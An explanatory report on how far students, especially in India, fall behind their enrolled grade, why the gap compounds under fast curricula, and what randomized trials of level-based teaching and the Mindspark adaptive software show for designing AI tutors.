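# Aligning AI Tutors to Learners' Actual Levels Rather Than Their Grade

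## How far students are behind their grade, and why the gap grows

When pupils in 40 schools in Rajasthan, a large state in northern India, took a diagnostic test in 2017, the average grade 8 student was at about a grade 4 level in mathematics. A hypothetical government-school student at that level can add, subtract, multiply and handle easy fractions, but her grade 8 class is doing algebra.

A student's enrolled grade is the school year she is registered in, regardless of what she can do. Her learning level is the grade whose material she has mastered. Measuring it requires a test that covers several grades, because a grade 8 exam would show only that she hasn't mastered grade 8 material. The curriculum mismatch is the gap between the level of her class's lessons and her learning level, which in her case is four grades.

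An AI tutor is a tutoring program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write its replies. Because it works with one student at a time, it could in principle teach this girl grade 4 or 5 mathematics while her neighbour works on grade 8, which a teacher with forty students can hardly do. Whether AI tutors can find a student's real level and teach there depends on how they work and how developers train them. It also depends on the size and causes of the mismatch, which researchers had studied for years before such tutors existed.

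Much of the evidence on what helps students like her comes from randomized trials. Researchers randomly choose which students or schools get a programme, so that those with and without it differ at the start only by chance. They report effects in standard deviations (SD), where one SD is the typical spread of scores among students. An effect of 0.2 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

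### What the large surveys measure

The most direct count of children who lack basic skills comes from rural India. For ASER Centre's *Annual Status of Education Report 2024*, surveyors reached 649,491 children in 17,997 villages. According to ASER Centre's *National Findings from ASER 2024 survey* (2025), they picked 30 villages at random in each rural district and 20 households in each village, then tested every child aged 5 to 16 at home, one at a time. Testing at home also includes children who skip school or have left it.

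The reading test has four levels: letters, words, a simple grade 1 paragraph, and a grade 2 short story. The arithmetic test starts with recognising the numbers 1 to 9, then moves to numbers up to 99, two-digit subtraction with borrowing, and dividing a three-digit number by a one-digit number. The surveyor marks the highest level the child reaches comfortably, and children in grade 2 and grade 8 get the same tasks.

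In grade 5, 48.8% of children could read the grade 2 story and 30.7% could do the division. Even in grade 8, only 45.8% could do the division. The grade 5 shares have risen from 42.8% and 25.6% in 2022, after the pandemic closures, and basic arithmetic is now at its highest level in over a decade. But ASER tests nothing harder than grade 2 reading and simple division. Its results show how many children lack those skills, but not whether a grade 8 student who has them works at grade 4 or grade 8 level.

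In richer countries, the best-known measure is the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), a test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states. The 2025 round involved 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies. The OECD reported that one in five students across its member countries was a low performer in all three of science, mathematics and reading, up from 16% in 2022.

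A low performer is a student who scores below Level 2 on PISA's scale. In science, Level 2 begins at 410 points. The OECD average is 482, and 26% of students score below Level 2. OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* describes Level 2 as the point where students move from knowing some science to using it. They can, for instance, give a simple explanation of an everyday phenomenon or identify the evidence in a graph that supports a claim.

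That makes Level 2 a proficiency threshold, not a grade. A 15-year-old below it may be one year behind the class or five. Score gaps don't convert reliably into years of school. The OECD estimates that students of about this age gain some 20 points in a year of schooling, but it asks readers to treat the figure with caution. At that rate, the average science gap of 258 points between the 90th and 10th percentiles in OECD countries would equal almost thirteen years of school, more than most 15-year-olds have attended. For tutoring, it matters that 69% of the variation in PISA science scores lies within schools. Strong and weak students mostly attend the same schools, so a government could not reach the weak ones just by picking out bad schools.

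In early 2024, about 117,900 fourth-graders and 115,200 eighth-graders in the United States took the mathematics test of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). *Explore Results for the 2024 NAEP Mathematics Assessment*, from the federal education statistics office (NCES), puts 24% of fourth-graders below Basic, the lowest of NAEP's three standards. In grade 8 the share was nearly 40%, according to *The Nation's Report Card Shows Declines in Reading* (2025), from the board that sets policy for the test (NAGB). A fourth-grader below Basic in mathematics probably can't identify odd numbers. In reading, about 40% of fourth-graders and a third of eighth-graders were below Basic, the largest share ever recorded for eighth-graders. The 2024 figures are still the latest for these two grades, with results from the 2026 round due in early 2027.

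NAEP's standards don't correspond to grade levels either. NCES warns that Proficient, the middle standard, does not mean "on grade level", a phrase that each state defines for itself. A separate NAEP series describes its levels more directly in terms of skills. In NCES's *Reading and Mathematics Scores Improve for 9-Year-Old Students* (2026), 70% of 13-year-olds reached the level at which students have an initial understanding of the four operations and can solve one-step word problems. The other 30% did not, though most American students that age are in grade 7 or 8.

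American eighth-graders were also further apart in mathematics in 2024 than in 2022. The average score barely moved, but NCES's *2024 Mathematics Grades 4 & 8* reports that scores fell at the 10th and 25th percentiles and rose at the 75th and 90th. These were two different groups of students, so the comparison doesn't show whether any individual child fell behind. The trend is also not uniform across ages. Among 9-year-olds, the weaker students made significant gains between 2022 and 2025.

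### Gaps counted in grades

Measuring how many grades behind a student is requires giving her questions from many grades. Adaptive software, which tests each student and then sets exercises at the level it finds, does this routinely. Three trials of such programs have produced the best available measurements of how far behind students are.

The first set of figures comes from a trial in Delhi, where students used a program called Mindspark in after-school centres. In *Disrupting Education* (2016), the working paper on that trial, Karthik Muralidharan, Abhijeet Singh and Alejandro Ganimian estimated that the average student was 2.5 years behind the mathematics curriculum in grade 6 and 4.5 years behind by grade 9. These students' families had shown interest in extra lessons, so they might have been unusual. In *Adapting for scale* (2025), Muralidharan and Singh addressed this concern with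 a larger study of Mindspark, used during the school day in ordinary Rajasthan schools, where whole classes from grade 1 to grade 8 took the diagnostic test. They found a nearly identical pattern in the middle grades. In *How Can Developing Countries Address Heterogeneity in Students' Preparation for School?*, Ganimian and Djaker present a third set of figures, from Morazán in El Salvador, alongside the two from India.

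| Place and enrolled grade | Average gap in mathematics | Average gap in language | Spread within the grade, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi, grade 6 | 2.5 grades | 0.5 grades | six grade levels |
| Delhi, grade 9 | 4.5 grades | – | – |
| Rajasthan, grade 6 | 2.9 grades | 1.5 grades | six grade levels |
| Rajasthan, grade 8 | about 4 grades | about 2 grades | seven grade levels (grade 2 to grade 8) |
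| Morazán, grade 6 | 3.5 grades | – | five grade levels |

The gap between students' level and their grade grows as they move through school. In Rajasthan, the average level in mathematics rises at roughly half the pace of the textbooks, so students learn about four years' worth of mathematics in eight years of school. The shortfall is smaller in language, perhaps because children come across Hindi outside lessons more often than long division.

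The spread of levels within a class may matter more to a teacher than the average. A grade 8 class in Rajasthan can hold students at every level from grade 2 to grade 8. Muralidharan and Singh calculated that 79% of the variation in grade 8 mathematics levels, and 89% in Hindi, lies within classrooms rather than between them. Teaching grade 4 material to everyone instead of following the textbook would suit the average student but still be the wrong level for many others.

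The Indian figures come from the software's own diagnostic, so they depend on how its makers assigned questions to grades, and a difference of half a grade means little. They also compare different children in different grades at one point in time. This is less of a problem in Rajasthan because Indian schools at the time promoted every child automatically, so a child's enrolled grade was a fair measure of years spent in school. Muralidharan and Singh expect similar patterns in many poorer countries and possibly in richer ones. The PISA and NAEP results make that a reasonable guess for the United States or Europe, but they can't confirm it because those tests don't report results in grade levels.

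### How a fast curriculum leaves students behind

Children arrive at school unequally prepared, which can explain a constant gap, but a gap that widens every year among children in the same classrooms needs a further explanation. *The Negative Consequences of Overambitious Curricula in Developing Countries* (Pritchett and Beatty, 2012) proposes one by asking why the curriculum is so far ahead of the students, rather than the usual question of why the students are so far behind it. Pritchett and Beatty use "curriculum" to mean the level at which teaching actually happens, whether a ministry, a textbook or the teacher sets it.

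Students can be far behind their grade. India's official "minimum" levels of learning for grade 5 include adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing fractions, working with decimals to three places, and converting fractions to percentages. But when researchers asked grade 5 children in rural Andhra Pradesh who had eaten more chocolate, Rama with a third of a piece or Rita with a quarter, 9 per cent answered correctly.

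Pritchett and Beatty start from a single year of teaching. A lecture on current research in quantum physics helps a graduate student and is wasted on almost everybody else, and a beginner's piano lesson does nothing for a virtuoso. So a student's gain depends on how far her skill is from the level of the lesson. Let *s* be her skill at the start of the year, *c* the level on which the teaching centres, *h* the most that anyone can learn in the year, and *r* the full width of the range of students whom the lesson reaches. Then

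gain = *h* × (1 − |*s* − *c*| / (*r*/2)), if |*s* − *c*| is less than *r*/2, and otherwise zero.

On a graph this is a triangle, with its peak at the student whom the lesson fits exactly. With *h* set at 66 points and *r* at 330, on a scale like PISA's, a perfectly placed student gains 66 points in the year. Each point of distance between the student and the lesson reduces that gain by 0.4 points, so a student 165 points away learns nothing.

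If a class has an average skill of 340 and the teaching centres on that level, the average student gains 66 points and a weak student at 300 gains 50. If the same teacher, with the same skill and effort, centres the teaching on 460 instead, the average student gains 18 points and the weak student gains 2.

The second step is to string the years together. Each year the curriculum moves up by a fixed amount, the pace, and everyone moves to the next grade. A student who gains less than the pace begins the next year further from the lesson than she began this one, and so she gains less again. With Pritchett and Beatty's numbers, the arithmetic for a student who is behind but still within reach comes out as

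next year's gap = 1.4 × this year's gap + (pace − 66).

If the curriculum advances 66 points a year, the same rate as a well-taught student, the last term is zero and the gap compounds at 40% a year.

The same proportions can be expressed in grades. Suppose that a student gains one grade from a year of well-aimed teaching, that the curriculum moves up one grade a year, and that students can learn from lessons up to 2.5 grades above their level. A child enters grade 1 already 0.4 of a grade behind the lessons.

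| Enrolled grade | Learning level at start of year | Gap | Learned during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 2.22 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 2.90 | 1.10 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 3.46 | 1.54 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 3.85 | 2.15 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 3.99 | 3.01 | 0 |
| 8 | 3.99 | 4.01 | 0 |

She starts grade 8 at a grade 4 level, the same as the Rajasthan student. The starting gap of 0.4 was chosen to produce this result; a child who entered 0.2 behind would be about two grades behind by grade 8. A classmate who entered on level would learn a full grade every year. The girl in the example can learn just as fast when lessons match her level, so with such lessons from the start she would have begun grade 8 at 7.6.

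At the start of grade 4 she is only about one grade behind and still learns more than half of what she could, so a teacher might not worry. Three years later she learns nothing, and extra effort spent on the grade 7 lesson would not help her. Better books or teaching raise *h* in the formula, but a student outside the range gains nothing from a higher *h*. Pritchett and Beatty use this to explain the puzzling result of a trial in Kenya, in which free textbooks for randomly chosen schools did not help the average student.

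In the example a child on level is safe. She stops being safe once the pace exceeds what good teaching can deliver, since then even a perfectly placed student slips a little in the first year, and the slippage compounds. Pritchett and Beatty simulated whole populations that began grade 1 with an average skill of 100, and changed only the pace:

| Curriculum pace, points per year | Average score in grade 8 |
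|---|---|
| 60 | 501 |
| 70 | 447 |
| 80 | 337 |
| 90 | 279 |
| 100 | 248 |

At a pace of 60, almost everyone was still learning in grade 8. At 70, a fifth of students had stopped learning by then, and at 90 almost nobody learned anything after grade 6. Even at a pace of 60, children who entered school with an average skill of 60 instead of 100 reached only 287 in grade 8. *A Structured Model of the Dynamics of Student Learning in Developing Countries* (Kaffenberger and Pritchett, 2021) later used a more flexible version of the model. In it, a slower curriculum added the equivalent of 1.6 years of schooling to average learning by grade 10, and teaching that reached a wider range of skill levels added one year.

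The simulation shows how large the effect of a fast curriculum could be. It is not evidence that fast curricula cause low learning in any real country, and Pritchett and Beatty are clear that a simulation proves nothing. They chose the triangle because it keeps the mathematics easy, and they concede that it produces a long tail of children left behind, unlike the distribution of scores on real tests. Their model also gives every child the same capacity to learn from a lesson that fits. The later figure of 1.6 years relies on the model's central assumption, so it can't be used to test that assumption.

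### What weak students learn in ordinary classes

Many children go through a year of school without learning the basics they lack, as the model predicts. In Andhra Pradesh, researchers gave the same questions to about 100,000 children in grades 2 to 5. Only 70% of fifth-graders could add two-digit numbers when no carrying was needed, compared with 40% of second-graders. Pritchett and Beatty reviewed several Indian datasets of this kind and found that, of the children who lack a basic skill at the start of a year, only about one in eight has it a year later. Most of those comparisons were between different children, but one study followed about 22,000 individual children from one grade to the next, and the rate on its mathematics questions was again about one in eight.

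Poor teaching across the board could produce flat learning just as the mismatch could. But if the model is right, the students furthest below the lesson should learn least within the same schools. Rajasthan is a good place to test this, because Muralidharan and Singh measured every grade there on a common scale and followed students in schools that carried on as usual. They sorted the students in each grade into fifths by their first score. In both mathematics and Hindi, each higher fifth then made more progress than the one below it. The order held when they sorted students by their score in the other subject, so lucky or unlucky guesses on one test are unlikely to have created the pattern.

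It is harder to say how little the bottom group learned. The Rajasthan analysis gives the other fifths' progress only relative to the lowest fifth, so the lowest fifth's own rate is unknown. For Delhi, *Disrupting education Appendices* (2017) reports that the researchers could not rule out that the bottom third of the comparison group, which did not get the software, made no academic progress. That fits the zeros at the bottom of the worked example. But the two Delhi tests were only about four and a half months apart and the trial was small, with 314 students offered the program, so it could easily have missed a modest gain.

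Other figures suggest that the model's cut-off is too sharp. Average levels in Rajasthan keep rising slowly in the upper grades, even though the average student there is more than 2.5 grades behind. If students learned nothing from lessons that far above their level, the averages should be nearly flat. In the ASER survey, the share of children who can divide is 15 percentage points higher in grade 8 than in grade 5, so some children learn this primary-school skill long after their textbooks stop covering it. Teachers go back over old material, relatives help, and a weak student may still be able to use a step or two of a lesson that is mostly out of reach. A curve that falls gradually would probably describe real classrooms better than a triangle with a sharp cut-off. The gap would still compound under such a curve, but more slowly.

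The harder objection is about cause. Students at the bottom of a class may learn little because the lesson is too hard for them, or because of whatever put them at the bottom, such as a home where nobody can help with schoolwork, frequent absence, or slower learning in any lesson. Any of these causes would produce the same ranking by fifths. If slow learning were the only cause, teaching these students at their own level would help them much less than it helps their classmates. But in the other half of the Rajasthan study, weak students who got lessons at their own level gained about as much, in absolute terms, as strong ones. Identifying the cause takes experiments that change the level of the teaching but not the students, since observing ordinary classes can't separate the two.

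## Trials that teach children by what they can do

Many of the trials that change the level of teaching have used a method from Pratham, a large Indian education charity. The method, called Teaching at the Right Level, groups children by their results on a short test instead of by grade, for an hour a day or a few weeks a year. TaRL Africa, an organisation that helps governments adopt the method, says it has reached more than 7 million children in 18 African countries.

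### How the method works

Pratham designed the method mainly for children in grades 3 to 5 who are well behind the syllabus. An instructor gives each child the oral test from the ASER survey, and the child's level is the highest step she passes. The passing mark for each step is low. In *The Limits of a “Great Buy”*, a review of trials of the method, Ardington, Menendez and Thunde (2026) note that a child who can name any three of ten letters counts as able to recognise letters.

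The instructors then group children from several grades by level, so a ten-year-old who can't read words may sit with eight-year-olds who can't either. Each group works on the next step up through games, stories and group exercises. Children who know their letters practise words, and children who can read words practise paragraphs. The instructors repeat the test at intervals and move children to a higher group as they improve. New instructors often get only a week of training, which is one reason village volunteers can run the classes.

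The method's steps end early, so the grade 8 girl from Rajasthan, who works at about a grade 4 level, would be at or near the top of the arithmetic test on her first day. Trials of this method therefore show what happens when someone teaches the first steps of reading and arithmetic to children who missed them. They provide little evidence about a teenager who needs a year or two of fractions before she can follow algebra.

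### Tutors, camps and telephone calls

The first trials began in 2001 in the western Indian cities of Mumbai and Vadodara. *Remedying Education* (Banerjee, Cole and colleagues, 2007) studied a programme that hired young women from the neighbourhood as tutors. For two hours of the school day, a tutor took the weakest children in grade 3 or 4 out of their class and taught them basic reading and arithmetic in a small group. Tutors were assigned at random across 77 schools in Mumbai and 122 in Vadodara.

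Banerjee, Cole and colleagues report that average scores rose by 0.28 SD across all children in the schools with tutors, mostly because the weakest children gained so much. By the second year, mathematics scores were up by 0.32 SD in Mumbai and 0.37 SD in Vadodara, but reading improved only in Vadodara. A year after the tutoring ended, the gains of the children it had targeted had fallen to about 0.10 SD. Their classmates, who had spent two hours a day in a smaller class following the usual lessons, made no detectable gains.

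Pratham then took its reading classes to villages in Uttar Pradesh, where volunteers taught children after school in 2005 and 2006. The researchers estimated that attending made a child about 22 percentage points more likely to be able to read at least letters. But only 8% of children attended, and only 17% of the weakest readers did, so the average child in these villages hardly benefited. Any tutor that students have to seek out in their own time, human or software, could have the same problem.

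In 2013 Pratham returned to the state with a version that reached nearly every child. Banerjee, Banerji and colleagues (2016), in *Mainstreaming an Effective Intervention*, compared about 120 schools in each of four groups. In two of the groups, Pratham's staff and volunteers all but took over the school for forty days, in bursts of either ten or twenty days. They sorted grades 3 to 5 by level and taught reading and mathematics for about an hour and a half each per day, with a further ten-day camp in the summer holidays. A third group of schools got only the materials, and the rest carried on as usual. (One of the researchers, Rukmini Banerji, runs Pratham, though she took no part in collecting or analysing the data.)

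The ten-day camps raised scores by 0.70 SD in language and 0.69 SD in mathematics, and the twenty-day camps by about 0.6 SD in both. No other trial of the method has found gains near this size. Ardington and colleagues warn that where most children cluster at the bottom of a short test, a modest gain can look huge in standard deviations. That warning is fair, but the share of children who could read also rose substantially. Before the camps, 15% of children could read a simple paragraph or a story. By the end, 24% could do so in the comparison schools and 49% in the schools with camps.

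The camps also give reason to doubt that weak students are simply slow to learn. Many of these children had sat through two or more years of school without learning to recognise letters. In the ten-day camps, children who began at that level moved up 0.77 of a level more than similar children in comparison schools. For children who could already read words or a paragraph, the difference was 0.45 of a level. The steps on the test are not equally hard, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but children at the very bottom clearly could learn when someone taught them what they were missing.

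The result did not repeat in Assam, in north-eastern India, where Pratham ran three ten-day camps in schools in 2018 and 2019 with the same teaching method and tests. The camps alone produced no measurable gain, while camps plus parent-run village study groups raised reading by 0.11 SD and mathematics by 0.09 SD. Nyqvist and Guariso (2022) found no explanation for the difference from Uttar Pradesh in the children's starting levels, their backgrounds, the timing of the tests or the schools themselves. Assam's children got 30 days of camp instead of 50, but it is hard to believe that twenty days explain a drop from 0.7 SD to no measurable gain.

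During the pandemic school closures, researchers tried level-based teaching by phone. *Building Resilient Education Systems* (Angrist, Ainomugisha and colleagues, 2023) evaluated a programme in which families got mathematics problems by text message and a weekly call from a tutor. The 20-minute calls covered whatever operation the child was ready for, according to a summary of the same name by IPA, which ran the Philippine part of the trial. A first trial in Botswana found a gain of 0.12 SD. Trials in five more countries followed, with 16,936 households, and Ideas for India's *Building resilient education systems* gives the average gain from calls and texts together as 0.33 SD. Of all these programmes, the phone calls are the most like an AI tutor, because the tutor talks to one child rather than a class.

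### Why trained teachers went back to the textbook

Volunteers and charity staff can't teach every child in India, so from 2008 Pratham and two state governments tried to get ordinary teachers to use the method. In Bihar and Uttarakhand, Banerjee, Banerji and colleagues randomly chose villages, about 40 for each version of the programme, and followed the children for two school years. Some villages got materials and teacher training, and others got volunteers as well. In 2012, the researchers tested a redesigned programme in 400 schools in Haryana, a richer state. Observers visited schools in all three states to see what teachers were doing.

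| Programme | Teachers with training | Classes using the materials | Classes grouped by level | Gain in language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bihar, training | 67% | 58% | 4% | none detected |
| Bihar, training and after-school volunteers | 67% | 64% | 0% | 0.13 SD |
| Uttarakhand, training | 28% | 26% | 10% | none detected |
| Uttarakhand, training and volunteers in class | 45% | 34% | 6% | none detected |
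| Haryana, training and a reserved hour | 96% | 74% (in that hour) | over 90% (in that hour) | 0.15 SD |

In Bihar most teachers had the training and more than half of the classes used Pratham's materials, but hardly anyone regrouped the children. Teachers kept teaching from the grade's textbook. The only children in Bihar who gained during the school year were those in villages where volunteers taught by level after school. In Uttarakhand the volunteers worked inside the classroom, and teachers used them as assistants for the ordinary lesson.

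Government teachers in Bihar could evidently teach remedial classes well when they had no syllabus to get through and the state paid them extra. In June 2008 they ran a month of these classes during the summer holidays, with some help from volunteers. Language scores in those villages rose by 0.09 SD, even though only 23% of children attended. If only those who attended gained, their average gain was nearly 0.4 SD.

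During the school year, teachers had several reasons to go back to the textbook. Each grade has a set syllabus and children are promoted automatically, so nobody has to reteach what a class has missed. Banerjee, Banerji and colleagues add that teachers have strong incentives to focus on their best students. The training in Bihar and Uttarakhand set aside no specific time for the new method, so each hour a teacher spent on letters left an hour less for the textbook. Teachers in Uttar Pradesh told the researchers that the camps worked well, but they didn't see such teaching as part of their core job. About 60% of them never took part in the camps at their own schools.

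In Haryana the government took this choice away from teachers by requiring schools in the programme to use a newly added hour of the school day for teaching reading by level. Children in grades 3 to 5 moved to a room for their group during that hour, which made it easy for visitors to check whether the school was complying. Government supervisors taught with the method for 15 to 20 days before training the teachers, and then kept visiting. Because all of this changed at once, nobody can say which part mattered most. Outside the reserved hour, however, virtually no teacher in these schools grouped children by level. Schools at first taught mathematics this way too, but stopped when midway tests showed little progress, and mathematics scores did not improve.

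An AI tutor has no textbook to finish, but it could also drift toward teaching by grade. Students will mostly bring it homework for their grade, and a school that buys one will probably want it to follow the syllabus. A tutor that can teach at a grade 4 level may still spend its time on grade 8 questions unless someone reserves time for the grade 4 work.

### Government programmes in Africa

The largest test so far of delivery by regular teachers comes from Zambia, where the government's version of the method, Catch Up, runs in more than 5,000 schools. Between 2022 and 2024, Andreas de Barros and Theresa Lubozha followed 8,025 third-graders in 273 schools, some with the programme and some without. J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, published their results in *Targeting Foundational Skills to Improve Learning at Scale in Zambia*. After two years, literacy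 was up by 0.10 SD and numeracy by 0.15 SD, at a cost of $9.63 per student. On a given day, only a third of the students were in a Catch Up class, largely because about half of the sample were absent, had dropped out or had changed schools.

The gains in mathematics were narrow. Students gained 0.40 SD on the skills that Catch Up teaches, such as recognising numbers and subtracting. They gained almost nothing in closely related skills, such as applying arithmetic to a problem. In *Targeting Foundational Skills at Scale* (2026), de Barros and Lubozha report no detectable transfer to adjacent areas of mathematics within two years.

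The longer-run results look better. De Barros and Lubozha also analysed 4.4 million scores from Zambia's grade 7 leaving exams and found that students from years and places with full exposure to Catch Up scored 0.14 SD higher in language and 0.11 SD higher in mathematics. Basic skills may take several years to raise scores, as children use them in later lessons. But this analysis relies on differences in when the programme reached each area, not on random assignment. If the areas that got Catch Up early were improving faster for other reasons, the estimates would be too high. The exam students could also have had three years of the programme, from grade 3 to grade 5, while the children in the trial had two.

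A trial in Côte d'Ivoire raises a different worry, that gains on a short test may not appear on more detailed ones. *Impacts of Targeted Instruction with Mobile-Based Support on Teachers and Students* (2026) covers 167 schools and 3,808 students, with regular teachers teaching by level for 45 minutes a day. Ardington and colleagues report that literacy rose by 0.16 SD and numeracy by 0.28 SD on the ASER test, but they found no significant effect on two more detailed tests of basic skills. Students whom the ASER test placed at the subtraction level scored only 35% on the subtraction part of the more detailed test. Teachers had used the ASER test throughout the trial to form the groups, so the children may partly have learned the test. A few quick questions may also overstate what a child can do, which matters for any tutor that relies on a short test to decide what to teach.

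### How much of the gain comes from the level

Ardington and colleagues count 25 statistically significant effects and 21 null ones across the trials they reviewed, with most of the significant effects below 0.2 SD. They conclude that an expert panel backed by the World Bank went too far when it called this kind of teaching a "great buy". Their review came out before the results from Zambia, which would add two modest gains to the count. The count seems about right as a verdict on the programmes governments can buy, but it is less useful for judging whether level matters. The teachers in Uttarakhand hardly ever taught by level, so their null results show that the training failed, but not what teaching by level would have done. The null result in Assam is more troubling because the camps there did take place.

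The successful trials have the opposite problem, since most of them changed several things along with the level. *Peer Effects, Teacher Incentives, and the Impact of Tracking* (Duflo, Dupas and Kremer, 2011), a trial in Kenya, comes closest to changing only one thing. It covered 121 primary schools that each had a single first-grade class. Every school got a second teacher and split the class in two. In 61 schools the split was random, and the other 60 put the stronger half of the children in one class and the weaker half in the other. The trial assigned teachers to the classes at random. Both sets of schools thus had the same class sizes, the same kinds of teacher and the same hours.

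After 18 months, average scores were 0.14 SD higher in the schools that sorted, though Ardington and colleagues read this difference as falling short of conventional statistical significance. Adjusted for starting scores, the gain was 0.19 SD for the stronger half and 0.16 SD for the weaker half. The weaker half gained despite losing their stronger classmates, which suggests that strong classmates were not what mattered most. Their gains were mostly in simple sums, while the stronger half gained more in harder ones. Both halves probably gained because teachers could aim lessons better at a narrower range of children. Duflo and colleagues' model makes the same assumption about a student's distance from the lesson that Pritchett and Beatty later made.

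A trial in Ghana helps show whether extra teaching time matters. Assistants from a government youth employment scheme taught weak students by level for an hour a day, four days a week, during school hours in some schools and after school in others. By the third year, scores had risen by 0.14 SD with lessons during school hours and 0.15 SD with lessons after school. The extra hour made almost no difference, so children taught during school hours lost almost nothing by missing ordinary lessons. In another set of schools, the regular teachers grouped and taught the students themselves. Scores there rose by 0.08 SD, even though observers found teachers with their assigned groups in only about a third of sessions.

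| Trial | Gain | What changed besides the level |
|---|---|---|
| Tutors in Indian cities | 0.28 SD | smaller groups, new staff |
| Camps in Uttar Pradesh | 0.6 to 0.7 SD | new staff, new materials, ten extra days in summer |
| Reserved hour in Haryana | 0.15 SD (reading) | new materials, close supervision, perhaps more time on reading |
| Telephone tutoring, five countries | 0.33 SD | extra time, one-to-one attention |
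| Catch Up in Zambia | 0.10 and 0.15 SD | new teaching routines, extra lessons |
| Sorting in Kenya | 0.14 SD | classmates |
| Ghana, sorting by regular teachers | 0.08 SD | teacher training, classmates |

In Zambia, the programme adds teaching time by design, because its lessons have to fall outside regular school hours. They usually run between noon and 2 p.m., according to *Teacher Centered Interventions to Improve the Quality of Catch Up Implementation* (2025) by VVOB, an education organisation that helps run the programme. But in Haryana, the comparison schools had the longer day too, though they may have spent the added hour on other subjects.

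The trials that held time and staff roughly constant, in Kenya, Haryana and Ghana, found gains of about 0.1 to 0.15 SD. That is a reasonable estimate of what lessons better matched to children's levels achieve when ordinary teachers give them. It may well be too low for a tutor that teaches each student at her level all the time, because children in Haryana got only one hour of such lessons a day and children in Ghana often got less. The far larger gains in Uttar Pradesh were probably due in large part to energetic outsiders working in schools where little teaching was going on. None of these trials gave two groups of children the same teaching for the same time while matching the level to the children in only one group. That is very hard to do with human teachers, who adjust to their students, but researchers have since done it within a single piece of software.

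## Trials of software that places each student by a test

The software is Mindspark, the adaptive program that was the source of the Delhi and Rajasthan figures on how far behind students are. Educational Initiatives, an Indian company that specialises in testing, developed it over about ten years. Mindspark has more than 45,000 questions and uses no language model. People wrote the rules that decide which question comes next, and *Disrupting Education* describes those rules, as of 2017, in its appendices.

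### From the placement test to the next exercise

A new student starts with a diagnostic test that runs from grade 1 questions up to those of her enrolled grade. If she gets more than 75% of her own grade's questions right, she moves on to the next grade's questions, and she can continue to higher grades in the same way. If she gets 25% or less right at the grade above her own, the test stops. The result only decides where she begins. After that, the program chooses exercises based on her earlier answers, so it can correct a wrong placement.

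The mathematics content is a long series of small steps. For example, whole-number operations include addition, which includes addition on a number line, which includes moving between points on the line. A student has to pass each step before she gets the next, because later skills depend on earlier ones. The Hindi content is organised more loosely. A child can follow part of a story without knowing every word, so the program moves her between easier and harder passages.

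When a student fails a step, the program may take her through an explanation line by line, return to the basics of the concept, or give her more questions. In some topics it also checks which mistakes she makes, since two students with the same score may need different help. In one exercise, students pick the larger of two decimals 30 times. A student who picks 3.27 over 3.3 is probably reading the digits after the point as whole numbers, and 27 is more than 3. A student who picks 3.18 over 3.27 may instead believe that hundredths are worth more than tenths, as hundreds are worth more than tens, so she decides by comparing 8 hundredths with 7. Another student thinks 0.27 is larger than 0.39 because she treats them as 1/27 and 1/39.

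Educational Initiatives found these patterns in its data, then interviewed students to learn what they had been thinking. Only 5%, 4% and 3% of students make the three mistakes, so a teacher with a class of forty would have one or two students making each one and could easily miss them. Mindspark gives each of these students follow-up exercises for their particular mistake.

The feedback is less refined than this example suggests. For some questions the program doesn't explain a wrong answer, for others it gives every student the same explanation, and only sometimes does it give one that depends on the answer the student chose. It also can't recognise a mistake unless its makers have already found it and written a rule for it. Still, it finds a student's level and keeps giving her work there, even when that is several grades below her class. An AI tutor would have to do both for a student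 who is behind.

### After school in Delhi

The Delhi trial covered 619 students, mostly in grades 6 to 9, whose families had applied for places at Mindspark's after-school centres. A lottery gave free places to 314 of them. The centres spent two days a week on mathematics, two on Hindi and one on English, and students chose the subject on the sixth day. The published version of *Disrupting Education* reports that after about four and a half months, the lottery winners were 0.37 SD ahead in mathematics and 0.23 SD ahead in Hindi.

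The researchers measured this with their own paper tests, so that practice on a computer would not count as learning. They chose the questions without consulting the company, though some came from older tests that the company had written. On these, the winners' share of correct mathematics answers was 10 percentage points higher than the other students', compared with 7 points on the remaining questions. Familiarity with the company's style of question may have helped the winners a little, but they also did better on the other questions.

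Strong and weak students gained about the same amount from the software, but the weakest gained the most relative to what they would have learned without it.

A gain of 0.37 SD in under five months is very large, and several things besides matching the teaching to each student's level probably contributed. The winners got extra hours of teaching, part of it from an instructor in a small group. The groups mixed students from many grades, so the instructor could not have taught each student at the right level, but time with an attentive adult may help anyway. The applicants' school marks in mathematics had also been 0.14 SD above their schoolmates'.

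### During the school day in Rajasthan

Most students will never go to an after-school centre, so Muralidharan and Singh tested whether Mindspark could work inside ordinary government schools, where it would have to replace lessons. They recruited 80 schools and randomly chose 40 to get a computer lab. About 6,500 students a year, from grades 1 to 8, used the program for three mathematics periods and three Hindi periods a week. Those periods equalled about a quarter of the usual time for the two subjects in the lower grades and up to half in grades 6 to 8, though schools took some of the time from other subjects. When there were too few computers, two students shared one. A local assistant, paid about $150 a month, kept the computers running but did not teach.

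After 18 months, students in these schools were 0.22 SD ahead in mathematics and 0.20 SD ahead in Hindi. Students in the other schools gained 0.47 SD and 0.31 SD over the same period, so the program increased gains by about half in mathematics and two-thirds in Hindi. In grades 6 to 8, the effect on mathematics was 0.25 SD, equal to the comparison students' entire gain in those grades over the same period.

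The program's own diagnostic test gives a similar result, measured in grade levels. Students who took it in November 2017 and again in the summer of 2019 had moved up 1.7 grades in mathematics. That is about one grade per year, enough to keep them from falling further behind their grade. The usual pace in these schools was about half a grade per year. No comparison group took this test, so the figure is less reliable than the trial's main result.

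Students also improved on the questions one would expect if the exercises matched their levels. Muralidharan and Singh split the mathematics questions into easy and hard ones for each grade and looked at the effect on the share of correct answers:

| Students, by starting score | Effect on easy questions | Effect on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest third | 6 points | 4 points |
| Middle third | 4 points | 7 points |
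| Strongest third | 2 points | 9 points |

Schools with the labs partly made up for the lost lessons, and in grades 6 to 8 their total timetabled hours in mathematics and Hindi, including the lab, were about 25% higher than in the comparison schools. The extra time can't explain much of the gain, because the effects were nearly the same in classes where total hours had not changed, at 0.21 SD in mathematics and 0.18 SD in Hindi.

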